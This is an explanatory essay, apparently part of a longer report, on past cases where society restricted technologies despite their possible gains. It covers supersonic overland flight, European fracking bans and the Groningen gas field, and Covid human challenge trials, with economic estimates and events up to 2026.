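An aircraft below Mach 1 sends pressure waves ahead of it, so the air starts to move aside before it arrives. Above Mach 1 the aircraft outruns those waves, and they pile up into shock waves, which are sudden jumps in pressure. As they travel down, the shock waves from different parts of the aircraft merge into two, one from the nose and one from the tail, and people on the ground hear a crack like thunder. Concorde's boom raised the air pressure by only about 2 pounds per square foot (psf), roughly the increase from riding a lift down two or three floors. But according to *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight*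 (2026), the FAA's proposal to replace its ban, the pressure rises within three to six thousandths of a second, so even a weak boom is startling.

A supersonic aircraft makes a boom for as long as it stays above Mach 1, not just when it "breaks the sound barrier". Its shock waves trail behind it in a cone, like the wake of a boat, and everyone beneath the route hears the boom as the cone passes. By a common rule of thumb, the affected strip is a mile wide for every 1,000 feet of altitude, so an airliner at 50,000 feet would boom a strip about 50 miles wide. Airlines could not route these flights away from houses, as airports can with departures, because there is no empty strip that wide between New York and Los Angeles.

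### Eight booms a day in Oklahoma City

Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962, and the following year President Kennedy committed the US government to helping American companies build a faster and larger rival. The FAA needed to know how many sonic booms the public would put up with. It tested this on Oklahoma City without asking residents or elected officials, according to Slate's *Oklahoma City sonic boom tests terrified residents in 1964* (2014). The city was likely to be friendly because one job in four was in aircraft manufacturing, and the Chamber of Commerce held a dinner to celebrate.

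From February to July 1964, military jets flew over Oklahoma City eight times a day. They usually started at seven in the morning, and some construction workers timed their lunch break by the noon boom. AvGeekery's *FAA's Operation Bongo Mark 2 Proved Supersonic Flights Land Weren't Feasible* reports 1,253 booms in total, and 147 broken windows in two of the tallest buildings during the first 14 weeks. Residents made 655 complaints in the first week. By the end, the FAA's message centre had received 12,389 calls and letters, according to News 9's *Mysterious 'Boom' Comes 50 Years After Infamous Oklahoma Sonic Boom Study*. Nearly 10,000 people complained of damage, mostly cracked plaster and broken glass, but the Air Force accepted only about 6% of the claims.

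The National Opinion Research Center in Chicago interviewed residents during the tests. Paul Borsky, who wrote *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms* (1965), directed the study. In the most commonly quoted figures, 73% of those interviewed said they could live with eight booms a day indefinitely and 25% said they could not. News 9 reports that more than 90% thought they could get used to the booms. The higher figure may come from an earlier round of interviews, when people had heard fewer booms.

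The FAA emphasised the majority. But a quarter of a city of 500,000 is a large number of people to disturb every day, and the test probably understated the opposition. Residents knew the test would end within months, the aircraft flew only by day, and many families depended on the aircraft industry. The interviewers also suspected that people complained less because they thought complaining was futile.

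### The vote of 1971 and the rule of 1973

At the end of 1966 Boeing won the contest to design the American aircraft, with plans for an airliner that would carry about 300 passengers at almost three times the speed of sound. In 1967 William Shurcliff, a physicist at Harvard, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which bought newspaper advertisements and lobbied Congress. Economists doubted that the aircraft would be profitable, and some scientists feared that its exhaust would damage the ozone layer. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to stop funding it, the Senate by 51 votes to 46. By then the government had spent close to $1 billion. When the House tried to restore the money in May, Boeing's chairman said that restarting would cost at least $500 million more, and the Senate refused.

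Congress ended the American supersonic airliner programme two years before the FAA banned supersonic flight over land. Boeing could have continued with private money but chose not to. The prospect of a ban may still have discouraged investment, because the FAA had published its draft rule in April 1970 and investors could see that routes across America would probably close.

The FAA explained the final rule in the Federal Register. Some commenters had asked it to regulate the boom itself instead of the aircraft's speed. The agency refused because nobody had evidence for what an acceptable boom would be, and because pilots could not tell how loud their boom was on the ground. Every supersonic cockpit has a Machmeter, so a limit of Mach 1 would be easy to follow and enforce.

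The ban was reasonable in 1973, but it applied to a supersonic aircraft nobody could hear just as it did to Concorde. Companies could apply to fly test aircraft in designated areas. On paper, they could also get permission to fly elsewhere if they showed that no measurable boom would reach the ground under all foreseeable conditions. The FAA deliberately placed the burden of proof on the companies.

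One industry commenter warned that the rule would make it unrealistic to seek finance for small supersonic aircraft, because a company would have to pay for design, prototypes and tests before it knew whether customers would be allowed to fly them. The FAA answered that the industry would have to weigh that risk against the size of the market. The agency said it was acting before any supersonic airliner was in service because it wanted to keep companies from investing on the assumption that it might one day permit regular booms over land. It hoped they would instead design aircraft to cruise efficiently near the speed of sound.

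The agency therefore knew that it was discouraging investment, but it did not estimate what the public would miss out on. It also rejected the opposite demand from commenters who wanted no supersonic tests at all, writing that abandoning an emerging technology was "not a rational substitute for its controlled growth".

### What happened to quieter designs

By the early 1970s engineers had worked out that a long, carefully shaped aircraft could keep its shock waves from merging, so that people would hear a soft thump. Proof came in 2003, when a government-funded team gave an F-5 fighter a new nose and measured a weaker boom on the ground.

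The 1973 rule discouraged private companies from developing quieter supersonic aircraft because it set no permissible noise level. The FAA could not choose a level without knowing how people reacted to quiet booms, researchers could not learn that without a quiet aircraft, and few companies would build one without knowing what level would be legal. According to the FAA's *Special Flight Authorizations for Supersonic Aircraft (2019)*, the officials who wrote the 1970s rules had expected more development, perhaps even permanent test corridors. By mid-2026 the FAA had issued only four authorisations to exceed Mach 1, the first in 2003 for the spacecraft SpaceShipOne, and it still lacked the data to determine what level of boom the public would tolerate.

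But the ban can't be the whole explanation. It never applied to military aircraft, and Congress could have paid for a quiet demonstrator at any time. In the 1990s NASA worked with Boeing and others on a 300-seat airliner that would fly supersonically only over water. NASA ended the programme in 1999, after Boeing lost interest because it expected the aircraft to cost too much. Aerion spent almost two decades designing a supersonic business jet and announced orders worth billions of dollars, but closed in 2021 because it could not raise the money to build the jet.

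### Concorde on the routes that stayed open

Concorde began carrying passengers in January 1976. Only 14 entered service, seven with British Airways and seven with Air France. They carried about 100 passengers each between London or Paris and New York in around three and a half hours, half the usual time. Their range of about 4,500 miles was too short to cross the Pacific nonstop from Los Angeles to Tokyo, regardless of any restrictions on sonic booms.

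The main problem was fuel. At cruising speed a Boeing 747 gets about 17 pounds of lift for each pound of drag, while Concorde at Mach 2 got only about 7, so it needed more than twice as much thrust for its weight. Its engines were unusually efficient at that speed, which made up for part of the difference. But fuel and structure took up so much of its weight that little was left for passengers, and Concorde burned almost three times as much fuel per seat as an early 747.

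A return ticket on Concorde between New York and London cost about $8,000 in 1997, more than 30 times the cheapest fare. Enough bankers and celebrities paid this for British Airways to make an operating profit, by most accounts £30 to £50 million in good years. But the airline had paid the British government only £16.5 million in 1984 for the aircraft, spare parts and the state's share of the profits. Developing Concorde had cost the British and French governments more than £1 billion in 1970s money, or over £70 million for each aircraft in service. Air France earned much less than British Airways. Demand never fully recovered after a crash near Paris killed 113 people in 2000, and both airlines retired their fleets in 2003.

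Airlines held options on more than 70 Concordes in the late 1960s, but Pan Am and TWA gave up theirs in January 1973, two months before the FAA issued its final rule, mainly because the aircraft carried too few passengers and cost too much to run. That autumn the price of oil began to rise fourfold. These problems weaken the argument that the £70 million per aircraft was a result of the ban. On that argument, the manufacturers might have sold 200 Concordes in an open American market and spread the development cost over all of them.

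The Soviet Union had no such ban. Its Tupolev Tu-144 carried passengers over land between Moscow and Alma-Ata, now Almaty, from November 1977. Aeroflot stopped after seven months and 55 flights, soon after a newer version crashed on a test flight. The airline was state-owned and its aircraft unreliable, so this is weak evidence of what private companies would have managed, but it shows that permission to fly over land was not enough to sustain a supersonic passenger service.

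### New York to Los Angeles

In *Technophobia has a body count*, an essay that also attacks restrictive AI laws, Daniel Jeffries imagines a 2025 without the backlash against sonic booms, in which travellers fly from New York to Los Angeles in 30 minutes. That would take a speed of about 5,000 miles per hour, almost four times Concorde's, so a realistic flight time would be longer.

The two cities are 2,475 miles apart. Suppose that climbing, descending and changing speed take up 400 miles of the trip, and that an ordinary jet and a supersonic one need the same time for this part. Over the other 2,075 miles the ordinary jet flies at 530 miles per hour. A supersonic aircraft that cruises at *v* miles per hour then saves

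2,075 × (1/530 − 1/*v*) hours.

A passenger would pay an extra fare of at most the time saved multiplied by what an hour is worth to them. The table uses $50 an hour, close to the average that the US Department of Transportation assumes for air travellers, and $200 for a well-paid executive.

| Cruising speed over land | Time saved | Extra fare at $50 an hour | Extra fare at $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
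| Mach 1.15 (760 mph) | 1.2 hours | $60 | $240 |
| Mach 1.7 (1,120 mph) | 2.1 hours | $105 | $420 |
| Mach 2 (1,320 mph) | 2.3 hours | $115 | $460 |

Kharina, MacDonald and Rutherford modelled a new supersonic airliner in *Environmental Performance of Emerging Commercial Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (2018), a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, and found that it would burn five to seven times as much fuel per passenger as comparable ordinary jets. An ordinary jet uses about 22 gallons per seat on this route, so at $2.50 a gallon the supersonic fare would have to cover $220 to $330 of extra fuel. At Mach 1.7, the time saved would not be worth that to anyone who values their time at less than about $105 to $157 an hour, even if the aircraft and crew cost no more than usual. The difference in fuel use is smaller for people who would otherwise fly business class, because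 their large seats already use more fuel. The same study puts the ratio for them at about three in the best case.

Eli Dourado and Samuel Hammond (2016) made the best-known case against the ban in *Make America Boom Again*, a paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University. They argued that the ban kept companies out of the market where supersonic flight could most easily have started, and that experience, newer engines and lighter materials would have made the aircraft cheaper. Private jets seem the most plausible starting point, because their owners already spend tens of millions of dollars to save time. Dourado and Hammond wanted the FAA to replace the speed limit with a noise limit set at roughly the loudness of a lawnmower or a motorcycle. Concorde, a government project from the 1960s, is poor evidence of what a private company could have built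 30 years later.

But Dourado and Hammond's argument is about quiet aircraft, and for loud ones the ban probably did more good than harm. If the strip beneath a flight from New York to Los Angeles were as densely populated as the mainland United States on average, it would contain about 11 million people. If 100 passengers each gained $420 worth of time, the flight would produce $42,000 of benefit before fuel costs. Eight such flights a day would produce about $123 million a year, or $11 for each person under the route. Those people would hear eight booms a day, which a quarter of the people interviewed in Oklahoma City had said they could not live with. An airline could have collected most of the $123 million in fares, while the noise would have disturbed people who never bought a ticket.

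Whether the ban blocked a worthwhile market therefore depends on whether someone would have built a quiet supersonic aircraft that enough people could afford. Aerion's failure suggests that cheap development was not assured. Ordinary jets were also a good substitute, and airlines later added flat beds and internet access to them. The forgone gain was probably small, at most a few billion dollars a year. Even that would require dozens of routes as busy as the one in the example, with most of the benefit left after fuel costs. If fuel and development costs would have stopped supersonic flight anyway, the ban prevented almost no gain.

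### Flying without an audible boom

The FAA could reopen the question in 2026 partly because pilots had shown that an aircraft can exceed Mach 1 without anyone on the ground hearing a boom. Sound travels faster in warm air, so as a shock wave descends into the warmer air near the ground, its path bends upwards. If the aircraft is not too fast, the wave turns back before it reaches the surface. Engineers call this Mach cutoff. In still air, the aircraft's speed limit for this effect is roughly the speed of sound at the ground, about 760 miles per hour, or Mach 1.15 at cruising height. Wind and temperature change the limit from day to day, so a pilot needs good forecasts along the whole route.

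Boom Supersonic, a company in Colorado, tried this with the XB-1, a small piloted jet. It first exceeded Mach 1 on 28 January 2025 over the Mojave Desert in California, and did so again on 10 February. Microphones on the ground recorded no audible boom. The demonstration was useful but not surprising, since NASA had already measured the same effect with a fighter. Boom claims that its planned airliner, Overture, could use the technique to cross the United States up to 90 minutes faster than an ordinary jet. The flight in the example above saves 1.2 hours. A traveller who values time at $200 an hour would pay an extra $240 for that, which would barely cover the lowest estimate of the extra fuel cost.

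NASA is pursuing the other approach with the X-59, a long, thin research aircraft whose shape should reduce the boom to a thump at much higher speeds. It first flew in October 2025, and NASA was testing it as of June 2026 (Rowe, 2026, *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*). NASA eventually plans to fly it over several American communities and ask residents what they think. Regulators would then have evidence of how people react to quiet booms, as they already have for loud ones from the Oklahoma City tests.

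### The repeal, so far

On 6 June 2025 Donald Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban and replace it with a noise standard. The order set a deadline of 3 December 2025, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), but the FAA did not publish its proposal until 2 July 2026. The comment period closed on 17 August.

Under the proposal, an airline could fly supersonically over land if the boom on the ground never exceeded 0.11 psf, about a twentieth of Concorde's. The airline would first have to show the FAA, by measurements or approved models, that it could keep to the limit. The FAA would then approve the operation once, instead of flight by flight or area by area. The FAA derived the limit from NASA's tests and from a 1980 study of the faint booms that reached New England from Concorde flights out at sea. In NASA's tests, booms at or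 below 0.11 psf were heard only as a low rumble, about as loud as background street noise. Because the limit allows hardly any boom, the FAA still has not decided how much of a boom the public should accept.

| Flight over US land | Rule in force in late 2026 | FAA proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Supersonic, at most 0.11 psf on the ground | Special authorisation for tests | Allowed once the FAA approves the operator's method |
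| Supersonic, with a quiet boom above 0.11 psf | Special authorisation for tests | No change |
| Supersonic, with a boom like Concorde's | Special authorisation for tests | No change |

If the X-59's thump exceeds 0.11 pounds per square foot, the FAA's proposal would not help airliners with that design. The FAA says it needs more research before it can set a limit for them. The agency also does not estimate the value of faster travel, because it does not know which routes airlines would fly, how many seats the aircraft would have or what tickets would cost. The only saving it calculates is $2.4 million in paperwork over five years.

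Congress is considering a bill that would make the change harder for a later administration to undo. The House passed it, the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act, in March 2026, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). The bill would require the FAA to allow supersonic flights without special permission if no boom reaches the ground, as DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026) explains. It has sponsors from both parties, but the Senate had not voted on it by August. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) notes that environmental and anti-noise groups were preparing to oppose the FAA's proposed rule.

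The 1973 ban, now section 91.817 of the federal aviation regulations, is still law in late 2026. The FAA aims to finish the new rule by mid-2027, along with a separate rule on take-off and landing noise that it plans to propose before the end of 2026. It does not expect a manufacturer to seek certification for a supersonic airliner until the second rule exists. Since 2008 its stated policy has been that supersonic aircraft must be as quiet around airports as ordinary jets, which is difficult for engines suited to supersonic flight.

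Other countries will decide for themselves whether to allow supersonic flight over land. West Germany, Switzerland and several of their neighbours restricted it in the 1970s. In its proposal, the FAA nevertheless describes foreign authorities as having no regulations on the subject, presumably meaning noise standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation body, tells governments to protect the public from unacceptable sonic booms but has never set a limit. Its environmental committee endorsed a take-off and landing standard in February 2025. The committee does not expect to finish a standard for quiet booms along the route before 2031, and the FAA decided not to wait for it.

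Boom still has to raise most of the several billion dollars it will cost to develop its airliner, Overture. In December 2025 it announced that it would sell a version of Overture's engine as a gas turbine to power AI data centres, and use the profits to help pay for the airliner.

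## Fracking bans and the 2022 gas price shock

Natural gas suddenly became more valuable while fracking bans were in force, which never happened to supersonic travel under the American ban. In August 2022, after Russia had cut its deliveries, gas in Europe cost more than ten times its usual price. France, Germany and England all had shale gas underground that they had decided not to extract. AI Impacts lists fracking "in some countries" among its possible cases of resisted temptation but has not investigated it.

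To get gas out of shale, a company drills down a kilometre or more, then sideways through the rock. It pumps in water, sand and some chemicals at high enough pressure to crack the shale, and the sand holds the cracks open so gas can flow out.

Opponents worry about water, because a badly sealed well can leak gas or chemicals into the groundwater it passes through, and the dirty water that comes back up needs disposal. They also worry about leaks into the air. Natural gas is mostly methane, which over 20 years warms the climate about 80 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide, so a leak of a few per cent can cancel the climate advantage of gas over coal. Fracking can also cause earthquakes by making a nearby fault slip, though most are too weak to feel.

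### Four bans

| Place | Legal instrument | What people knew about the gas |
|---|---|---|
| France | Act of parliament, July 2011 | 5.1 trillion cubic metres recoverable by a US government estimate, but no test wells |
| New York State | Regulator's decision, June 2015, then state law in 2020 | Same shale as in Pennsylvania, where companies were already producing |
| Germany | Federal law, in force from February 2017 | 0.3 to 2 trillion cubic metres recoverable |
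| England | Ministers' refusal to grant consents, from November 2019 | About 38 trillion cubic metres in the ground by a 2013 estimate, about a tenth of that by a 2019 one |

The French government granted exploration permits in the south in 2010, and residents found out only afterwards. Within months of the first large protests, parliament banned fracking. The government cancelled three permits, and in 2013 the Constitutional Council upheld the law against a challenge from a Texan company.

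New York officials reviewed the risks for six years and issued no permits for large-scale fracking in the meantime. In December 2014 the state's health commissioner concluded that there was too little evidence that it was safe. The German law banned fracking in shale and coal seams but let companies continue fracking in sandstone, as they had since the 1960s. It also allowed four scientific test wells, but nobody drilled them.

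After a magnitude 2.9 tremor near Blackpool in August 2019, ministers stopped fracking in England without passing a law. They announced that they would refuse the consents companies needed.

In each place an identifiable body decided to stop fracking, but only New York could judge how much it was giving up. The estimate of France's shale gas equalled more than a century of the country's gas use, but it was based on geological maps and comparisons with American shale.

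### What shale gas was worth to Americans

Hausman and Kellogg (2015), in *Welfare and Distributional Implications of Shale Gas*, calculated how much the United States gained from shale gas. US gas production grew by more than 25% between 2007 and 2013, after a decade of almost no growth. The recession also lowered gas prices, so they could not simply compare prices before and after the boom. Instead, they estimated what gas would have cost in 2013 if demand had been the same but supply conditions had not changed since 2007.

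To do this, they had to know how strongly buyers respond to price. Since consumption also affects the price, they needed price changes unrelated to the buyers in a given state. They used past cold weather in other states, which drains gas from storage and raises prices across the country. They concluded that the boom had lowered the price by $3.45 per thousand cubic feet, or 47%.

Consumers gained about $74 billion a year from the lower gas prices that fracking brought. Owners of existing wells lost $30 billion a year from the same price drop, and new wells brought in $4 billion. The net gain was $48 billion a year, about $150 per American or a third of 1% of the economy, before subtracting environmental damage. Hausman and Kellogg put the climate cost in 2013 at $3 billion to $28 billion and did not have the data to value the harm to groundwater.

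The companies that drilled the new wells therefore earned about a twentieth of what consumers gained, and gas producers as a group would have been richer without the boom. Here too, society would have lost much more from a ban than companies could have earned from the technology, though consumers noticed cheaper gas more easily than they would have noticed cleaner air from nuclear power.

In New York, landowners had the most to lose from a ban, since American landowners usually own the gas under their property and can lease it to a drilling company. *Valuation of Expectations* (Boslett, Guilfoos and Lang, 2015) compared house prices in New York with prices across the border in Pennsylvania, before and after the moratorium changed what buyers expected. The New York properties most likely to get both the income and the nuisance of drilling lost 23% of their value, or about $34,500 on a $150,000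 house.

Under certain assumptions, this means people expected the money from drilling to outweigh the harm. But buyers may have underestimated the harm. *The Housing Market Impacts of Shale Gas Development*, which also covers New York and Pennsylvania, found that homes near shale wells gained a little value if they had piped water and lost a lot if they depended on groundwater. House prices also don't reflect the harm to the climate or the benefit to people elsewhere who buy the gas.

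### Whether European shale would have paid

Poland is the best evidence of how much shale gas Europe gave up, because its government wanted the gas extracted. American officials had estimated that Poland had even more shale gas than France. Companies drilled about 70 wells, but too little gas came out and no well produced commercially. ExxonMobil left in 2012 and Chevron in 2015. French or German shale might have been better, but nobody has drilled enough wells there to know.

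Companies also lost interest in England. The government offered 88 onshore licences in 2016, and Drill or Drop's *Government ban on new onshore oil and gas licences* (2025) reports that only 10 still exist. The moratorium is partly responsible, since a licence is worth little without permission to frack. But Chris Cornelius, the geologist who founded Cuadrilla, which fracked near Blackpool, said in 2022 that British geology was too difficult for fracking on a useful scale.

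Fracking would probably not have made gas cheap for British households even if the wells had worked. American gas became cheap partly because it was hard to export. It had to be chilled into a liquid and loaded onto special tankers, so most of the extra gas stayed in the country. Pipelines connect Britain to its neighbours, so British drillers would have sold at the European price. The gain would have gone mainly to the companies and, through taxes, to the government. People living near the wells could not have leased out the gas beneath them, because the state owns it in Britain, as in France and Germany.

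### The summer of 2022

Before the pandemic, gas on the main European exchange usually cost around €20 per megawatt-hour. It averaged about €120 in 2022 and briefly passed €300 in late August. Ten billion cubic metres of gas, about a ninth of what Germany used in a year, contains roughly 100 million megawatt-hours of energy. If German shale could have supplied that much each year, the value of the gas would have risen from €2 billion a year to €12 billion.

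Only England lifted its ban. Liz Truss became prime minister in early September, and her government lifted it later that month. Keating reports in *Government moves to lift fracking ban in England* that ministers said it was "appropriate to pursue all means for increasing UK oil and gas production" and that the country should tolerate more disturbance from earthquakes.

Truss promised that companies would need local support, but Conservative MPs from the affected areas still objected. On 19 October Labour forced a vote on fracking, which ended in chaos among the Conservatives. Truss resigned the next day, though her tax plans had already ruined her standing. Rishi Sunak restored the moratorium within a week, citing the promise in his party's 2019 manifesto. It had been lifted for five weeks, and no one had fracked a well in that time.

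Critics who expect restrictions to give way as the potential gain grows can cite the fracking moratorium, a safety rule that ministers dropped within weeks of taking office. It was easy to drop because it was only a policy, not a law. Its return is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because it depended on the fall of a prime minister for mostly unrelated reasons, and hardly any company was pressing to drill.

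In Germany the finance minister, Christian Lindner of the Free Democrats, wanted to allow fracking. The economy minister, Robert Habeck of the Greens, replied that new wells would take years to help. The government instead kept its last nuclear reactors running longer, burned more coal and hurried to build terminals for liquefied natural gas (LNG). The first terminal opened in December 2022, less than ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2023 the United States supplied more than four-fifths of the LNG that arrived at German terminals, and most American gas comes from fracked shale.

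France also kept its ban and bought more American gas. In 2020 the energy company Engie, in which the French state is a large shareholder, backed out of a contract for LNG from Texas amid concern about emissions from fracking. It signed a 15-year contract with the same supplier in May 2022, after the price shock had weakened French objections to fracked gas.

Habeck's argument about time was sound. A company that started in autumn 2022 would have needed several years to test the shale and drill enough wells, and by the end of 2023 gas cost less than €40 per megawatt-hour. France and Germany could not have produced shale gas in time to benefit from the high prices, so the price shock was only a weak test of their bans.

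### The gas field that the Dutch closed

The Netherlands had gas it could use immediately. The Groningen field, in the north of the country, is the largest gas field in Europe outside Russia, and its gas flows from sandstone without large-scale fracking. In the 1970s the field produced nearly 80 billion cubic metres a year, according to NewsBase's *Dutch Senate clears law on Groningen's permanent closure*. Extraction lowered the pressure, which compacted the rock and made old faults slip. The resulting earthquakes are weak but shallow, and they have damaged thousands of buildings.

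After the strongest earthquake at the Groningen gas field, of magnitude 3.6 in 2012, the mining regulator advised the Dutch government to cut production as fast as possible. Production instead rose to 54 billion cubic metres the next year. In 2018 the government promised to close the field, and it capped production at 2.8 billion cubic metres for the year to October 2023. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2023 that the state and the gas companies had ignored the interests of the people of Groningen for the sake of money.

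The Dutch state had a strong financial reason to break this promise in 2022. JPT's *Groningen gas field to shut down for good* reports that the treasury had received about €363 billion from the field since the 1960s, while Shell and ExxonMobil, which owned the operating company NAM, had received about €66 billion. The state's share was therefore about 85%. In 2018 the regulator had treated 12 billion cubic metres a year as a safe level of production. At the average price of 2022, that much gas would have sold for about €14 billion. The state's 85% would have been about €12 billion, more than 1% of Dutch GDP.

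Hans Vijlbrief, the state secretary responsible for mining, described 2022 as a stress test that the country had passed without Groningen. According to the Eerste Kamer's *Beëindiging gaswinning Groningenveld*, the transcript of the Senate debate in April 2024, the cabinet had decided in the first month of the war to use the field only as a last resort, after cutting off gas to industry. That last resort was never needed, because the Dutch quickly added an LNG terminal and used 25% less gas.

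Vijlbrief told the senators that the field was unsafe, that earthquakes made people ill and destroyed communities, and that people would trust the state again only if it kept its promises. In January 2024 he had switched on two production sites for one cold day, as his agreement with NAM required, and people in Groningen immediately doubted that the field would close.

Senators from the farmers' party BBB asked why the government could not keep the field for emergencies, and said more than €150 billion was at stake. That is plausible as the sale value of the remaining gas. Companies could still extract about 450 billion cubic metres, or roughly 4.4 billion megawatt-hours, which would sell for around €130 billion at €30 per megawatt-hour, about the price that spring. But the money would arrive over decades, and part of it would go to extraction and repairs.

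The BBB senators also pointed out that, by the government's own reasoning, past production was now the main cause of the earthquakes, so a little new production would hardly add to the danger. The cabinet replied in the Eerste Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2024) that the earthquakes will end in the long run only if production stops. It added that even a reserve would need regular tests, each of which produces some gas, and that people in Groningen would lose trust again.

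This reply supports ending ordinary production better than it supports sealing the wells. The case for sealing them depends mainly on trust and on how unlikely the country was to need the gas. Vijlbrief put the chance of two extremely cold winters in a row at about 1 in 80,000. He admitted that this left out wars and attacks on pipelines, which are harder to estimate and were the senators' main worry.

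The Senate passed the law on 16 April 2024. The Eerste Kamer's *Stemming Beëindiging gaswinning Groningenveld* (2024) records that only three small parties voted against it and that BBB voted in favour. The law withdrew NAM's right to produce and required the company to dismantle the site. To seal a well, workers insert a metal plug, pour cement on top, watch for leaks for three months, then add a second plug and more cement.

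### A second shock

In 2026 war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the world's LNG, and governments had to decide again. In March most members of the Dutch lower house rejected a proposal by the right-wing party JA21 to keep the Groningen gas field as an emergency reserve. According to OOG TV's *Kabinet herhaalt* (2026), climate minister Stientje van Veldhoven said that the state had to keep its promise to Groningen to be reliable, and that it could build a reserve by buying and storing gas.

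Norway, by contrast, agreed in May to reopen three gas fields shut since 1998 (ANP's *Noorwegen heropent drie gasvelden voor Europese gasvoorziening*). The fields lie under the North Sea, where there are no houses to damage. Germany's shale ban was still in place when the second shock came. In November its cabinet approved a plan to store 24 terawatt-hours of gas, about a tenth of the country's storage capacity, at a cost of four to seven euros a year for an average household (Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesregierung beschließt strategische Gasreserve* (2026)).

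Britain is making its restrictions firmer. The Energy Independence Bill, which the government introduced on 4 November 2026, would end new onshore oil and gas licences in England, and Travers Smith's *The Energy Independence Bill* (2026) says it effectively bans fracking. The bill had not passed by late November. The moratorium still covers existing licences, but it does not cover fracking with smaller volumes of water, and ministers were reviewing their policy on that in January. The Conservatives and Reform UK have promised to overturn the wider ban on new licences, and *Burnham Moves to Outlaw New North Sea Drilling*, in the industry newsletter The Energy News Beat, notes that any later parliament can repeal it.

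France and New York had shown no sign of reconsidering their fracking bans. Uswitch's *What is fracking and is it safe?*, a consumer guide updated in 2026, still lists France among the countries that do not allow fracking. New York can buy gas from Pennsylvania, so its ban keeps drilling out of the state without depriving residents of shale gas.

A magnitude 3.4 earthquake shook the village of Zeerijp in November 2025, two years after normal production ended at the Groningen gas field. René Peters of TNO, a Dutch research institute that advises the government, told Stamm in *Wird in Groningen trotz Erdbeben bald wieder Gas gefördert?* that about 70 of the 300 wells were sealed and it would be better to leave the rest open. In October 2026 the regional authorities asked the political party JA21 not to submit a bill that would do this. Westerwolde Actueel's *Initiatiefwet JA21 zet basis onder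 herstel van Groningen en Noord-Drenthe onder druk* (2026) reports that the bill would allow some production to keep the wells working, and more in a gas crisis. NAM, the field's operator, expects the dismantling to take over ten years, so a later government that changed its mind soon would still have some wells to reopen.

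## Human challenge trials and solar geoengineering

If AI Impacts is right, restrictions on human challenge trials and solar geoengineering cost far more than Europe's decision to leave its gas in the ground. It estimates that slow vaccine testing cost the world $1 trillion to $10 trillion during the Covid pandemic, and that going without geoengineering will cost the same amount each year by mid-century. If these figures held up, the two cases would be the best answer to critics who say that society gives up only modest gains when it holds technologies back.

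### Infecting volunteers on purpose

To find out whether a vaccine works, a company normally gives thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and waits for some of them to catch the disease in everyday life. According to Asterisk's *From Warp Speed to 100 Days*, each Covid trial needed 100 to 200 infections for a clear answer, and Pfizer recruited over 40,000 people to get them. A human challenge trial avoids the wait because researchers deliberately infect the volunteers.

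In *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates*, Berry, Berry and colleagues (2020) simulated a human challenge trial with 250 young adults, 200 of whom get the vaccine. If the virus infects 90% of unvaccinated participants, about 45 of the other 50 catch it. A vaccine that halves the risk would leave about 90 of the 200 infected instead of 180, and the researchers would have the results two weeks after exposure.

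Preparing a human challenge trial takes much longer than running it. Researchers have to grow the virus to pharmaceutical standards, start with a low dose and raise it to find one that causes only mild illness, and set up isolation wards. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) puts the preparation time at 12 to 18 months normally and perhaps 8 at best.

Doctors have run challenge trials since 1796, when Edward Jenner gave a boy cowpox and then exposed him to smallpox. Some later researchers treated their subjects terribly, including those who infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis at the Willowbrook School in New York from 1954 to 1971. In 1972 Americans learned that government doctors in the Tuskegee study had watched syphilis progress in hundreds of Black men in Alabama for 40 years without treating them, even after penicillin became available. Tuskegee was not a challenge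 trial, because nobody infected the men on purpose, but it did the most to discredit research on human subjects.

Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, under which institutional review boards decide whether a proposed study is ethical. Researchers cannot appeal a board's decision. The boards have still approved dozens of challenge trials, for diseases such as malaria, cholera and dengue. Rick Korzekwa counts at least 60 worldwide between 1970 and 2018 in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* The restriction therefore mostly slows challenge trials, since each one needs a long review but no authority forbids the method.

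### Why the vaccines came first

In March 2020, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith proposed replacing the large final trials of Covid vaccines with challenge trials, which they thought could save many months (*Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*). About 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part.

*Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) traces what each institution then did. From the spring, the US government spent more than $18 billion on testing and manufacturing several vaccines at once, so companies no longer needed a quick trial to choose which vaccine to back. Pfizer and Moderna told Congress in July that they did not intend to run challenge trials. Both began conventional trials on 27 July, and the virus was spreading so widely by autumn that they had results in November. Both vaccines were over 90% effective,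 and the FDA authorised them in December.

Johnson & Johnson was months behind and feared the virus might become too rare for an ordinary trial, so it paid a Dutch university to prepare a strain for infecting volunteers. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ordered its own strain in August. Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH's work on infectious disease, called challenge trials a "Plan C or D". The first vaccines were ready before either strain.

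AI Impacts mainly blames the caution of review boards and the FDA. In Rosenheck's account, though, companies and officials lost interest before any board had to decide whether a Covid vaccine could be tested in a challenge trial. Most of them thought they were giving up very little.

### The British trial of 2021

Britain went ahead with a COVID-19 challenge trial, for which the government provided £33.6 million. A team led by Imperial College London chose volunteers whose risk of dying it calculated to be no more than 1 in 250,000. The first volunteers entered quarantine in London in March 2021, three months after Britain began vaccinating the public.

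The team recruited 36 healthy people aged 18 to 30 who had neither caught Covid nor been vaccinated against it. Staff put a tiny dose of virus into each volunteer's nose, 10 times the amount that infects half the cell cultures exposed to it. *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a later paper on the same volunteers, leaves out two who turned out to have developed antibodies before the trial. Eighteen of the other 34 had a sustained infection. Most of those 18 had mild symptoms, and nobody became seriously ill. The volunteers stayed in quarantine for at least 14 days, and *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* reports check-ups for about a year.

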